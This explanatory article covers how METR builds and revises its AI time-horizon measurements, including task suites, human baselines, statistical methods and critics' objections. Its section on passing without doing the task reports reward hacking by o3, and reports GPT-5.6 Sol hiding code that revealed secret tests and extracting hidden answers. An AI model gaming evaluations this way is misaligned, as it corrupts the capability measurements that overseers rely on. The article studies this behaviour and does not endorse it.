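# METR's AI time-horizon measurements: how they are built, how they have been revised, and what critics say

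## What a time horizon is and where the measure came from

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit institute that tests how capable AI models are and how much danger they might pose. Its best-known measurement is a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed on roughly half of its attempts at tasks that take such a person two hours. Since March 2025, METR has published time horizons for many leading models and plotted them against the models' release dates. The longest time horizon has grown exponentially, doubling at fairly regular intervals.

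METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists capability measurement alongside assessment of near-term risk from loss of control over AI and research on automated monitoring of AI behaviour. METR does some of this work inside AI companies and under their conditions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The time-horizon work is much more open. METR keeps some of the tasks private but publishes its analysis code and raw data, which outsiders have used to rework the results.

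### What benchmark scores left out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. By early 2025 scores were rising fast, but it was hard to tell what the gains meant in practice. A 90% score on a physics exam, for example, did not show whether a model could get through a morning of ordinary office work. In its March 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR noted that models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, yet could not reliably do relatively low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

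*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, traces part of the trouble to how people build benchmarks. The problems are often artificial. Some designers also pick problems because current models get them wrong, which biases any comparison with people; the paper cites HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. Benchmarks also saturate. Once models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, it can no longer tell strong models apart, and researchers move on to a harder one with its own scale.

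That last problem makes long-run comparison nearly impossible. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could do almost nothing on a test hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A test easy enough for GPT-2 would be trivial for Claude. Anyone measuring the progress between them had to estimate informally how much harder the newer benchmarks were.

Human working time puts tasks that take seconds and tasks that take weeks on a single scale. METR also chose it because the AI agents of early 2025 seemed to fail more often because they could not string many steps together than because they lacked the knowledge or skill for a single step. If so, task length captures something that even difficult exam questions mostly miss.

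Kwa and colleagues credit the researcher Richard Ngo with the earlier proposal to describe AI capabilities by human time, and they cite similar concepts in the work of Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra (who has since joined METR). Ngo used the term "t-AGI" for a system that beats most human experts on most intellectual tasks when the experts have time t to do them. METR added the measurement, by timing people on actual tasks and setting a rule for turning the results into a number. The work also had a practical motive, because many leading developers had promised to tie their safeguards to what their models could do, and such promises are easier to keep with a measure that people can track and forecast.

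### The procedure in outline

METR begins with a collection of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. The 2025 paper used 170. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person about three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the goal is to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

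METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's *human time*. The average is a geometric mean, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean would be. When METR has no usable timing for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own checks of the task.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model together with a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR runs it repeatedly, about eight times per task in the 2025 paper. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, so six successes in eight attempts is 75%.

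Each task now has a human time and a success rate for a given agent, and the success rate tends to fall as tasks get longer. In the March 2025 data, the models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to these results. The curve gives a predicted success rate for every task length, including lengths that no task in the collection has.

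The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR reads an 80% time horizon off the same curve. It is always shorter, because an agent can reach 80% reliability only on easier tasks. In the 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter.

Finally, METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date, usually with a *logarithmic scale* on the vertical axis. On this scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the distance from one minute to two minutes is the same as from one hour to two hours. On an ordinary scale, the newest models' horizons would be so much longer that the older models would be hard to tell apart near the bottom. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals also forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the steepness of the line gives the *doubling time*.

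### The first result, and the position in late 2026

When METR announced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at about one hour, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds. Going from two seconds to an hour is a factor of 1,800, or slightly less than eleven doublings. At seven months each, those doublings take a little over six years, which roughly matches the six years between the two models.

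Kwa and colleagues later published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. This version includes OpenAI's model o3, which has a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 207 days. Kwa and colleagues also warn that time horizons may have been growing faster since 2024, because o3's was above the long-run trend.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reported that progress was fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. It also reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement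 than at coding.

METR publishes most of its estimates of time horizons and doubling times with a *confidence interval*, a range that shows how far chance could have shifted the result. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals should contain the true value 95 times in 100. The interval for the 207-day doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. Intervals for single models are far wider. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, stressed that he and his colleagues intend the error bars to be taken seriously, because a somewhat different selection of tasks could have produced a very different number. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with an estimate of about 12 hours. In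 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and said she did not take the specific number literally.

The trend is much more certain than the points that make it up because all the models are tested on the same tasks. If the collection happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's time horizon comes out too long, and the whole line shifts upward while its slope stays roughly the same. Kwa and colleagues therefore put more trust in the slope than in the time horizon of any one model.

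### What the number does not mean

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time those tasks take humans. The name can suggest the length of time an AI can keep working, a misreading METR addresses first in the list of questions on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would write, test and look things up. A model with a two-hour time horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour, and an agent that ran unattended for a whole weekend would not necessarily have a weekend-long time horizon. Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, where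 "serial" means work in which one step has to wait for another.

A time horizon describes performance on METR's kind of task, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks come mostly from software and neighbouring fields, are self-contained, and have clear criteria for success, whereas much office work depends on other people and has no automatic test. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

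A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR's contractors know their field but are new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need much less time, so an eight-hour time horizon represents less than a day's work for an experienced employee.

METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. If a model solves 1,000 mathematics problems in a row, each of which would take a person an hour, METR counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could divide up the problems and finish in an hour. It treats a search for scattered facts in an enormous document the same way. METR pictures a typical task of several hours as something like debugging a complex system, which people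 could not divide up because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps a user only with the tasks in the mixed group.

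### How the plot became famous

These misunderstandings matter more because so many people have seen the plot. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee called it the most famous chart in AI. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, described it in a 2025 letter as "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, quoted that line before setting out its objections. By February 2026, the British local radio station Coast FM had carried a story, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), that opened by saying that on some days the whole tech world seems to hang on the latest update to one graph.

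Time horizons are appealing partly because an hour of work is easier to grasp than a score of 70% on a coding benchmark, and partly because the trend plots as a straight line that is easy to extend. METR extended it from the start. The simplest extrapolation in the 2025 paper had AI reaching a time horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Measurement errors affect this forecast less than one might expect. If every time horizon on the plot were ten times too long, each milestone would arrive only about two years later, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings and each doubling takes seven months. A critic who rejects the forecast because the time horizons are inflated therefore also has to explain why the slope is wrong or will not last.

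Forecasters quickly adopted the plot. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) observes that other famous charts of a coming AI takeoff often rest on the same concept and data. Naam considers this a weakness because figures from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from the plot suggest.

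## The task suite and how AI runs are scored

A model's time horizon depends on the *task suite*, the collection of tasks METR gives it. The suite behind the March 2025 results, TH1, had 170 tasks. TH1.1 replaced it in January 2026 and has 228, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues switched to a harder set. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR judged that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty in the results, because a different selection could often halve or double a model's time horizon.

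### Three sources of tasks

TH1 and TH1.1 draw on the same three sets of tasks.

| Set | Tasks in TH1 | Tasks in TH1.1 | Time a human needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Repair a language model whose word representations are scrambled |

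SWAA stands for Software Atomic Actions. METR wrote these tasks because even its easiest existing tasks were far too hard for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each is a single step of a kind that is common in software work. In the password example, the choices are a file called credentials.txt, some installation notes, a Python script and a game launcher. Other SWAA tasks involve sending an alert to the right team, choosing the right response to a request, filling in a missing word of code or doing simple arithmetic. METR's staff wrote 71 SWAA tasks without running any model on them, so that they could not favour questions that AI happened to find easy or hard. They then dropped the five that more than one human had failed.

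HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) makes up more than half the suite. It covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Each HCAST task has written instructions (usually no more than a few paragraphs), any files the agent needs, and a program that scores the result. The nine-minute task in the table involves oxDNA, a software package for simulating molecules. One of the tasks that take an expert several hours is to find a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

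Kwa and colleagues expect that people with a few years' experience in the field could do most HCAST tasks. METR did not pick the tasks to be as hard as possible. An agent can complete every one by typing commands and editing text, and most involve no images. METR favored text because models handle it better than pictures, so the suite leaves out much of what people do with a screen and a mouse.

RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, most of which have no natural finishing point. In Fix Embedding, the agent receives a small language model that no longer works because the lists of numbers representing words, or pieces of words, are attached to the wrong ones. The agent has to recover as much of the original performance as it can, and its score depends on how well the repaired model predicts ordinary web text. Other tasks include making a program run faster on a graphics chip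 and turning GPT-2 into a useful chatbot.

The three sets cover the range of task lengths unevenly. SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so few tasks fall in between and time horizons in that range are hard to measure. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. METR warns on its results page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

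### What qualifies as a task

METR wants each task to be self-contained, meaning that everything needed is in the instructions, the supplied files or public sources. Fixing a bug that only a long-serving employee could trace, because it resembles one from two years ago, would not qualify. Each task must also be well specified, with a clear criterion for success that a program can check, and must be a single piece of work that people could not easily divide up.

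These rules make the comparison between humans and AI fairer because both start with the same information and neither has to guess what the scorer wants. They also make the tasks tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues had at least one person complete each task to check that it was possible as written, though some of these people were METR staff working outside the timed conditions.

A model can misread even a short instruction. One HCAST task includes a question about the tallest building in the world in 1972, and in one attempt GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, looked only at buildings completed that year. Kwa and colleagues treat this as the model's mistake, since the ordinary reading is clear enough. In other cases METR has decided that the task was at fault, and when it assembled TH1.1 it rewrote or removed tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring.

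The rules set requirements for each task but don't determine how many tasks of each kind to include. METR (2026) acknowledged when announcing TH1.1 that it had updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. METR can't draw a random sample of the world's software work because no complete list of that work exists. The suite consists of tasks that METR and its contributors thought of, managed to build and could check.

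Some tasks are near-copies of each other. An agent might have to create a three-by-three crossword in one task and a five-by-five crossword in another. An agent that can do one can probably do the other, so the second result adds less information than a result on an unrelated task would. METR therefore groups similar tasks into *task families* and gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. A task with no similar tasks has a weight of 1. In a family of sixteen, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts four times as much as a single unrelated task instead of sixteen times as much.

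The effect is largest for SWAA, whose 66 tasks fall into only five families. Together, they can count for no more than about 18 unrelated tasks. When METR tried dropping the weights in its March 2026 analysis, time horizons changed by less than 10%.

### From a new model to a table of passes and failures

METR starts an evaluation by getting access to the model and learning how it behaves. If the model's weights are public, METR also looks for a company that can run it correctly without keeping any data, since private tasks that were kept could end up in a future model's training data.

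METR next tries the model on a small *development set* of tasks that do not count towards the result. It uses these tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as a model formatting its commands in a way the scaffold can't read. Keeping these tasks separate prevents METR from adjusting the scaffold until it happens to work well on the scored tasks.

For most models in the 2025 paper, METR used a simple scaffold. The model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit. OpenAI's o1 had trouble acting as an agent this way, so METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. At each step, the model drafts a plan and proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It then rates each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the best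 average rating. METR now also considers Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, as scaffolds. The choice of scaffold can affect the result, although the estimates changed little when METR switched evaluation software for TH1.1.

Once the scaffold is settled, METR runs the agent on the main suite. Under the procedure METR described in 2026, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, compared with about eight in the 2025 paper. Each attempt has a limit on time and on *tokens*, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. METR checks afterwards whether the limits were generous enough that the agent didn't fail merely because it ran out. The full set of about 1,000 attempts could in theory finish in a day, but it usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks and tasks need repairs.

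METR then scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. Many tasks allow only those two outcomes, but others have a continuous score and need a pass mark. On HCAST tasks, METR uses the target score that the *baseliners*, the professionals it timed, also had to reach. On RE-Bench, the baseliners had no target and were given eight hours to get the best score they could. The pass mark is the average score of those who worked for between seven and nine hours. It may be somewhat higher than it would be if the experts had worked unaided, because the RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools.

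A pass mark also hides near misses. If a model always scores just below the mark on a task, its success rate is 0%, and a slight improvement could raise it to 100%. Such jumps should partly even out across a couple of hundred tasks, but they can matter a great deal where the suite has only a few tasks of a given length.

### Passing without doing the task

Because a program scores the runs, a model can sometimes score well without doing the work, which is called *reward hacking*. For instance, an agent asked to speed up a calculation might find the stored correct answer and return it.

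Reward hacking was uncommon on most tasks in 2025. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 did it in 0.7% of its HCAST attempts, though METR may have missed some. On RE-Bench, o3 did it in around 30% of attempts, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and on one task it eventually did it in every attempt. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because agents could see the entire scoring program, which made the program easier to get around and may also have given the model the idea. Harder tasks and different scaffolds could also have contributed.

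METR looks for reward hacking by having language models read the records of the attempts, searching the records for keywords and reading some of them manually. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious cases and correct the scores. One of the original RE-Bench tasks is to build a language model without certain standard operations. Kwa and colleagues note that AI agents sometimes used the banned operations indirectly, in ways that no automatic check could detect, but they found that this made no meaningful difference to their results.

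By mid-2026, cheating could determine the whole result of a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the TH1.1 tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same type of scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

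Under its standard rule, METR marks such attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, many times the length of the longest task in the suite. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

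The standard rule is sensible if the aim is to credit only legitimate solutions, but it can understate what a model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been available. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because the judgment relied partly on the trend, it does not independently test whether the trend was continuing.

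### Do AI companies train for the tasks that decide the result?

A model's score can be misleading even if the model doesn't cheat. If its developer has trained it heavily on the kinds of problem in the suite, it may solve them and still be much weaker at everything else. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by a researcher who had also written a paper on long tasks, makes this objection in detail.

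The best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, but the researcher counted only 14 tasks of that length in METR's data at the time. A strong model passes nearly all the very short tasks and fails nearly all the very long ones, so the point where its success rate crosses 50% depends heavily on the tasks in between. Solving one or two more of the 14 could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

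The researcher next considered the tasks' topics. METR keeps the contents of most HCAST tasks private, but the paper that introduced HCAST describes the topic of each one. By those descriptions, most tasks of about this length were either machine-learning engineering or "capture the flag" contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text. AI companies want their models to have both skills, and the post shows that OpenAI named them as targets for its Codex models. A company that wanted a longer time horizon could generate practice problems of these kinds or buy them from a contractor. The researcher did not accuse any company of doing so to improve its results on the plot. The companies had other reasons to train for these skills, and the plot would be a poor guide to other work whatever their motives.

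Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse effect. It succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours, which pulled its time horizon down to 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them security contests. The researcher suspected that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training because the same skills help attackers. If so, a company's policy on one dangerous skill had shortened its model's time horizon for software work in general. The post gives no direct evidence for this, and the researcher could not tell exactly which 14 HCAST tasks METR had used.

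A METR employee who co-wrote the 2025 paper replied under the post, disagreeing with some of its claims but ranking the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons. The researcher who wrote the post then partly conceded a separate complaint about METR's choice of curve, and came to see the overlap between the tasks and the companies' priorities as the more serious problem.

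Three months later, METR addressed part of the objection by publishing time horizons recalculated from the private tasks alone. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks have public instructions and solutions: one of the 66 from SWAA, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. Each comes with an unenforced request not to train on it. If companies had trained their models on these tasks anyway, the models' time horizons should be shorter when those tasks are excluded.

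Removing the public tasks changed most models' time horizons by only 5 to 10%, in some cases upwards. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% time horizons generally shifted more, and they fell somewhat for most recent models.

METR traced the drop for Opus 4.6 almost entirely to RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Such a large improvement on published tasks could mean that the model had seen them in training, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks, found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised information about the RE-Bench tasks, and judged the high scores legitimate.

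METR's more ordinary explanation was that Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at tasks like those in RE-Bench, where the agent tries to get the highest score it can, including in Anthropic's own tests. The pass marks may have exaggerated the improvement, because a model that goes from slightly below a typical expert to slightly above one can go from failing every time to passing every time. The family weights may also have added to it, since METR's labels suggest that each RE-Bench task is its own family and so has full weight.

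The 40% drop therefore looks more like a result of the suite having few long tasks than of training on the answers. It is still large, given that the change removed only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, along with some shorter ones. If time horizons double every seven months, the drop equals about five months of progress. The lower estimate is still within the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

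The comparison provides little evidence about the researcher's larger worry, that companies train for the same kinds of task. METR's private tasks come from the same fields as its public ones, and anyone can read what most of the private tasks are about. A model trained on thousands of other security contests would probably do well on METR's private contests too, so removing the public tasks would hardly change its time horizon.

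## How the human times are measured

METR expresses time horizons in human working time, so any error in the human times carries over to the horizons. If every task took people half as long as METR recorded, every model's time horizon would be half as long too. An error that varied with task length could also change the doubling time.

### Who the baseliners are and how they work

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. In a Transformer critique of METR's time-horizon plot, Nathan Witkin cites figures from the paper that introduced HCAST, in which 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each.

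METR wanted to time people who might plausibly do such work for a living. David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said in the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that timing random people would not be very useful, because they don't do these tasks in the real world. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that when only people with the right background are timed, the results don't reflect how rare a skill is. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may take no longer than someone else multiplying 67 by 34 by hand, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein said that METR wanted to factor expertise out and get closer to the number of actions a task requires.

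Baseliners attempt HCAST tasks in the same computing environment as the AI agents and generally get the same instructions and tools. METR doesn't let them use AI. It records their screens and audio, reviews the recordings for cheating and discards attempts that broke the rules.

METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received half their hourly rate for the average time all baseliners had spent on it. The fastest person to succeed also received their full hourly rate for that time. On a task that took two hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would get a bonus of $80 for succeeding and another $160 for being the fastest.

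METR timed the other two sets of tasks, RE-Bench and SWAA, differently. It gives every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours, the fixed time people had to work on it. SWAA tasks are so short that the seconds or tens of seconds the usual setup adds to each attempt would have badly distorted the timings. METR staff instead did them in a web app built for the purpose, which started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person answered. Each SWAA task has three or four timings.

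Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Rein, speaking from memory, said the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands.

### From several attempts to one number

METR calculates the human time for a task from successful attempts only. It takes the geometric mean, which means multiplying together the times of all *n* successful attempts and taking the *n*th root.

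Suppose four people try a task. Three succeed, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up after eight hours. The human time is the geometric mean of the three successful times, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Their arithmetic mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean is lower because it balances a person who takes twice as long as usual against one who takes half as long.

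Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean to average people's times on a task because those times tend to vary by multiples, and because the geometric mean predicts model performance better than the arithmetic mean does. The arithmetic mean would make the averages about 25% longer, according to METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits.

The two-hour figure excludes the fourth person, even though their eight hours of unfinished work show that the task can take longer than that. If they had finished at eight hours, the geometric mean of all four times would have been about 2 hours 50 minutes. They would have needed more time, so the true figure is higher. Survival analysis, a family of statistical methods common in medical research, can use such incomplete attempts. Rein thought METR would need more attempts per task to use it well.

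METR also had reason to distrust the failed attempts, because many baseliners seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as lacking the right expertise, being interrupted or getting bored. The pay scheme added to the problem, because people could often earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on to a task that suited them better. When someone quits early, the time they spent is almost no evidence of how long the task takes.

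Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that dropping failures makes human times too short, and therefore models' time horizons too. They expect the bias to be greatest on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. METR also paid for at most eight hours per task, so it had little chance of recording slower successes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates the effect with two imaginary tasks. One takes people 1 to 10 hours and the other 1 to 100 hours, with every time in the range equally likely. If METR manages to time both, it gets about the same human time for each, because only people who finish within eight hours count.

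### Tasks that nobody timed successfully

When METR has no successful timing for a task, a researcher estimates its length, partly from the lengths of similar tasks.

In TH1, 21 HCAST tasks had estimates of this kind. In TH1.1, 29% of all tasks do, and the share is far higher among long tasks. When METR released TH1.1, it reported human baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the other 26 had estimates. About a fifth of the shorter tasks have estimates. Rein explained that long tasks need people with more specialised skills and cost more to time, and that more of the people who attempt them fail.

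The five may be the RE-Bench tasks, since TH1.1 contains exactly five of them and METR sets the human time for each at eight hours. If so, METR has not measured how long people take to finish any task in the group of eight hours or more.

Estimates of human time can be obviously wrong. A person who contributed a task to HCAST found that METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR revised the human times of 26 existing tasks when it assembled TH1.1.

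These weaknesses matter more as models improve. A ten-minute time horizon is based mostly on tasks that people were timed doing, while a ten-hour horizon depends heavily on estimates of how long people would take. Cotra gave this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

### Working without context

Even when the timing is careful, the person being timed is like a new hire who doesn't yet know the project. METR ran a small experiment to see how much this matters. It took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of its own code repositories and split one in two because it contained two separate pieces of work. METR recorded how long the maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took to resolve each issue, then gave some of the same issues to outside contractors from its pool of baseliners. The maintainers scored the solutions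 as they would score a colleague's work, giving 1 to a change they could accept as it stood, 0.75 to one with trivial flaws, 0.25 to one that needed small corrections first, and 0 to one that needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Contractor's time as a multiple of maintainer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
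| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | about 5.5 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slightly different version) | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the gap as 5 to 18 times. The lowest ratio probably understates the difference, because the contractor who spent 113 minutes on issue 8 did not produce a change the maintainers could accept.

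METR also ran GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the issues. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. For example, issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The models failed in all 30 attempts, which would be very surprising for a five-minute task but is unsurprising for one that takes an hour and a half.

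Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques the project used, and one had to ask what a particular program was. The models were familiar with the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

The experiment covers only four comparisons in one repository, so its multiples are a rough guide. They should also be smaller on the task suite, because METR designs its tasks to need little background, but some of the effect remains. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead may partly explain why tasks barely get harder for AI as human time rises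 from 2 to 30 minutes, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

On its results page, METR says its baseliners' lack of context probably makes its human times longer than an expert would need. But Kwa and colleagues think the baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the times shorter. In its January note, METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be even faster.

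Using insiders' times would leave the doubling time unchanged only if insiders were faster by the same factor on every task. In the repository experiment, the maintainer took four times as long on issue 8 as on each of the other three, but the contractors took less than twice as long on it. This is consistent with contractors needing a fixed amount of time to get oriented, which takes up a larger share of the time on short tasks.

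METR saw a similar pattern when it timed its baseliners on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. Annotators had judged that an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need less than 15 minutes for each of four bugs. The baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two bugs that the annotators had estimated at one to four hours, the baseliners took two to three hours.

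If this pattern held across the suite, using insiders' times would make AI progress look faster, because each doubling in a newcomer's time would be more than a doubling in an insider's. The post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* raises this possibility and another, that people start to benefit from learning a project's context only on tasks longer than those in the comparison. In that case, models have yet to compete with people at their best. METR's experiment can't settle the matter, because the one long issue, which took a maintainer almost four hours, has no contractor time.

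### How noisy the times are

People with similar backgrounds can take very different amounts of time to complete the same task. In its March 2026 analysis, METR estimated the size of this variation from tasks that several people had completed. It assumed that each successful time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. To judge researchers' estimates of task length, METR compared them with the successful times people later recorded on the same tasks.

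About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. If a task's true length is two hours, about 80% of successful attempts would take between 40 minutes and six hours, and about 80% of estimates would fall between 30 minutes and eight hours.

Averaging several successful attempts reduces the random error in a task's human time. In METR's model, the natural logarithm of the random factor follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.78 for a single attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. The standard deviation for the average of *n* successful attempts is 0.78/√*n*. With three attempts it is 0.45, so 80% of the resulting human times fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true value.

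Random errors can still push time horizons in one direction. Some tasks have the longest recorded times only because someone was unusually slow or a researcher guessed too high. A strong model that passes such a task gets credit for a longer task than it actually completed. METR therefore suspects that noise lengthens the best models' 50% time horizons, while it tends to shorten 80% time horizons.

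METR can't remove the noise from its data, so it estimated the noise's effect by adding more, using a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). For each of several levels of extra noise, it made 200 altered copies of the human times, leaving the SWAA times unchanged because they are more exact. It recalculated the time horizon from each copy and fitted a curve to the results. The curve multiplies the time horizon by e^(*βλ*), where *λ* is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the existing noise, and *β* is a number METR estimates from the simulations. The original data correspond to *λ* = 0, and METR extended the curve back to *λ* = −1, which represents data with no noise.

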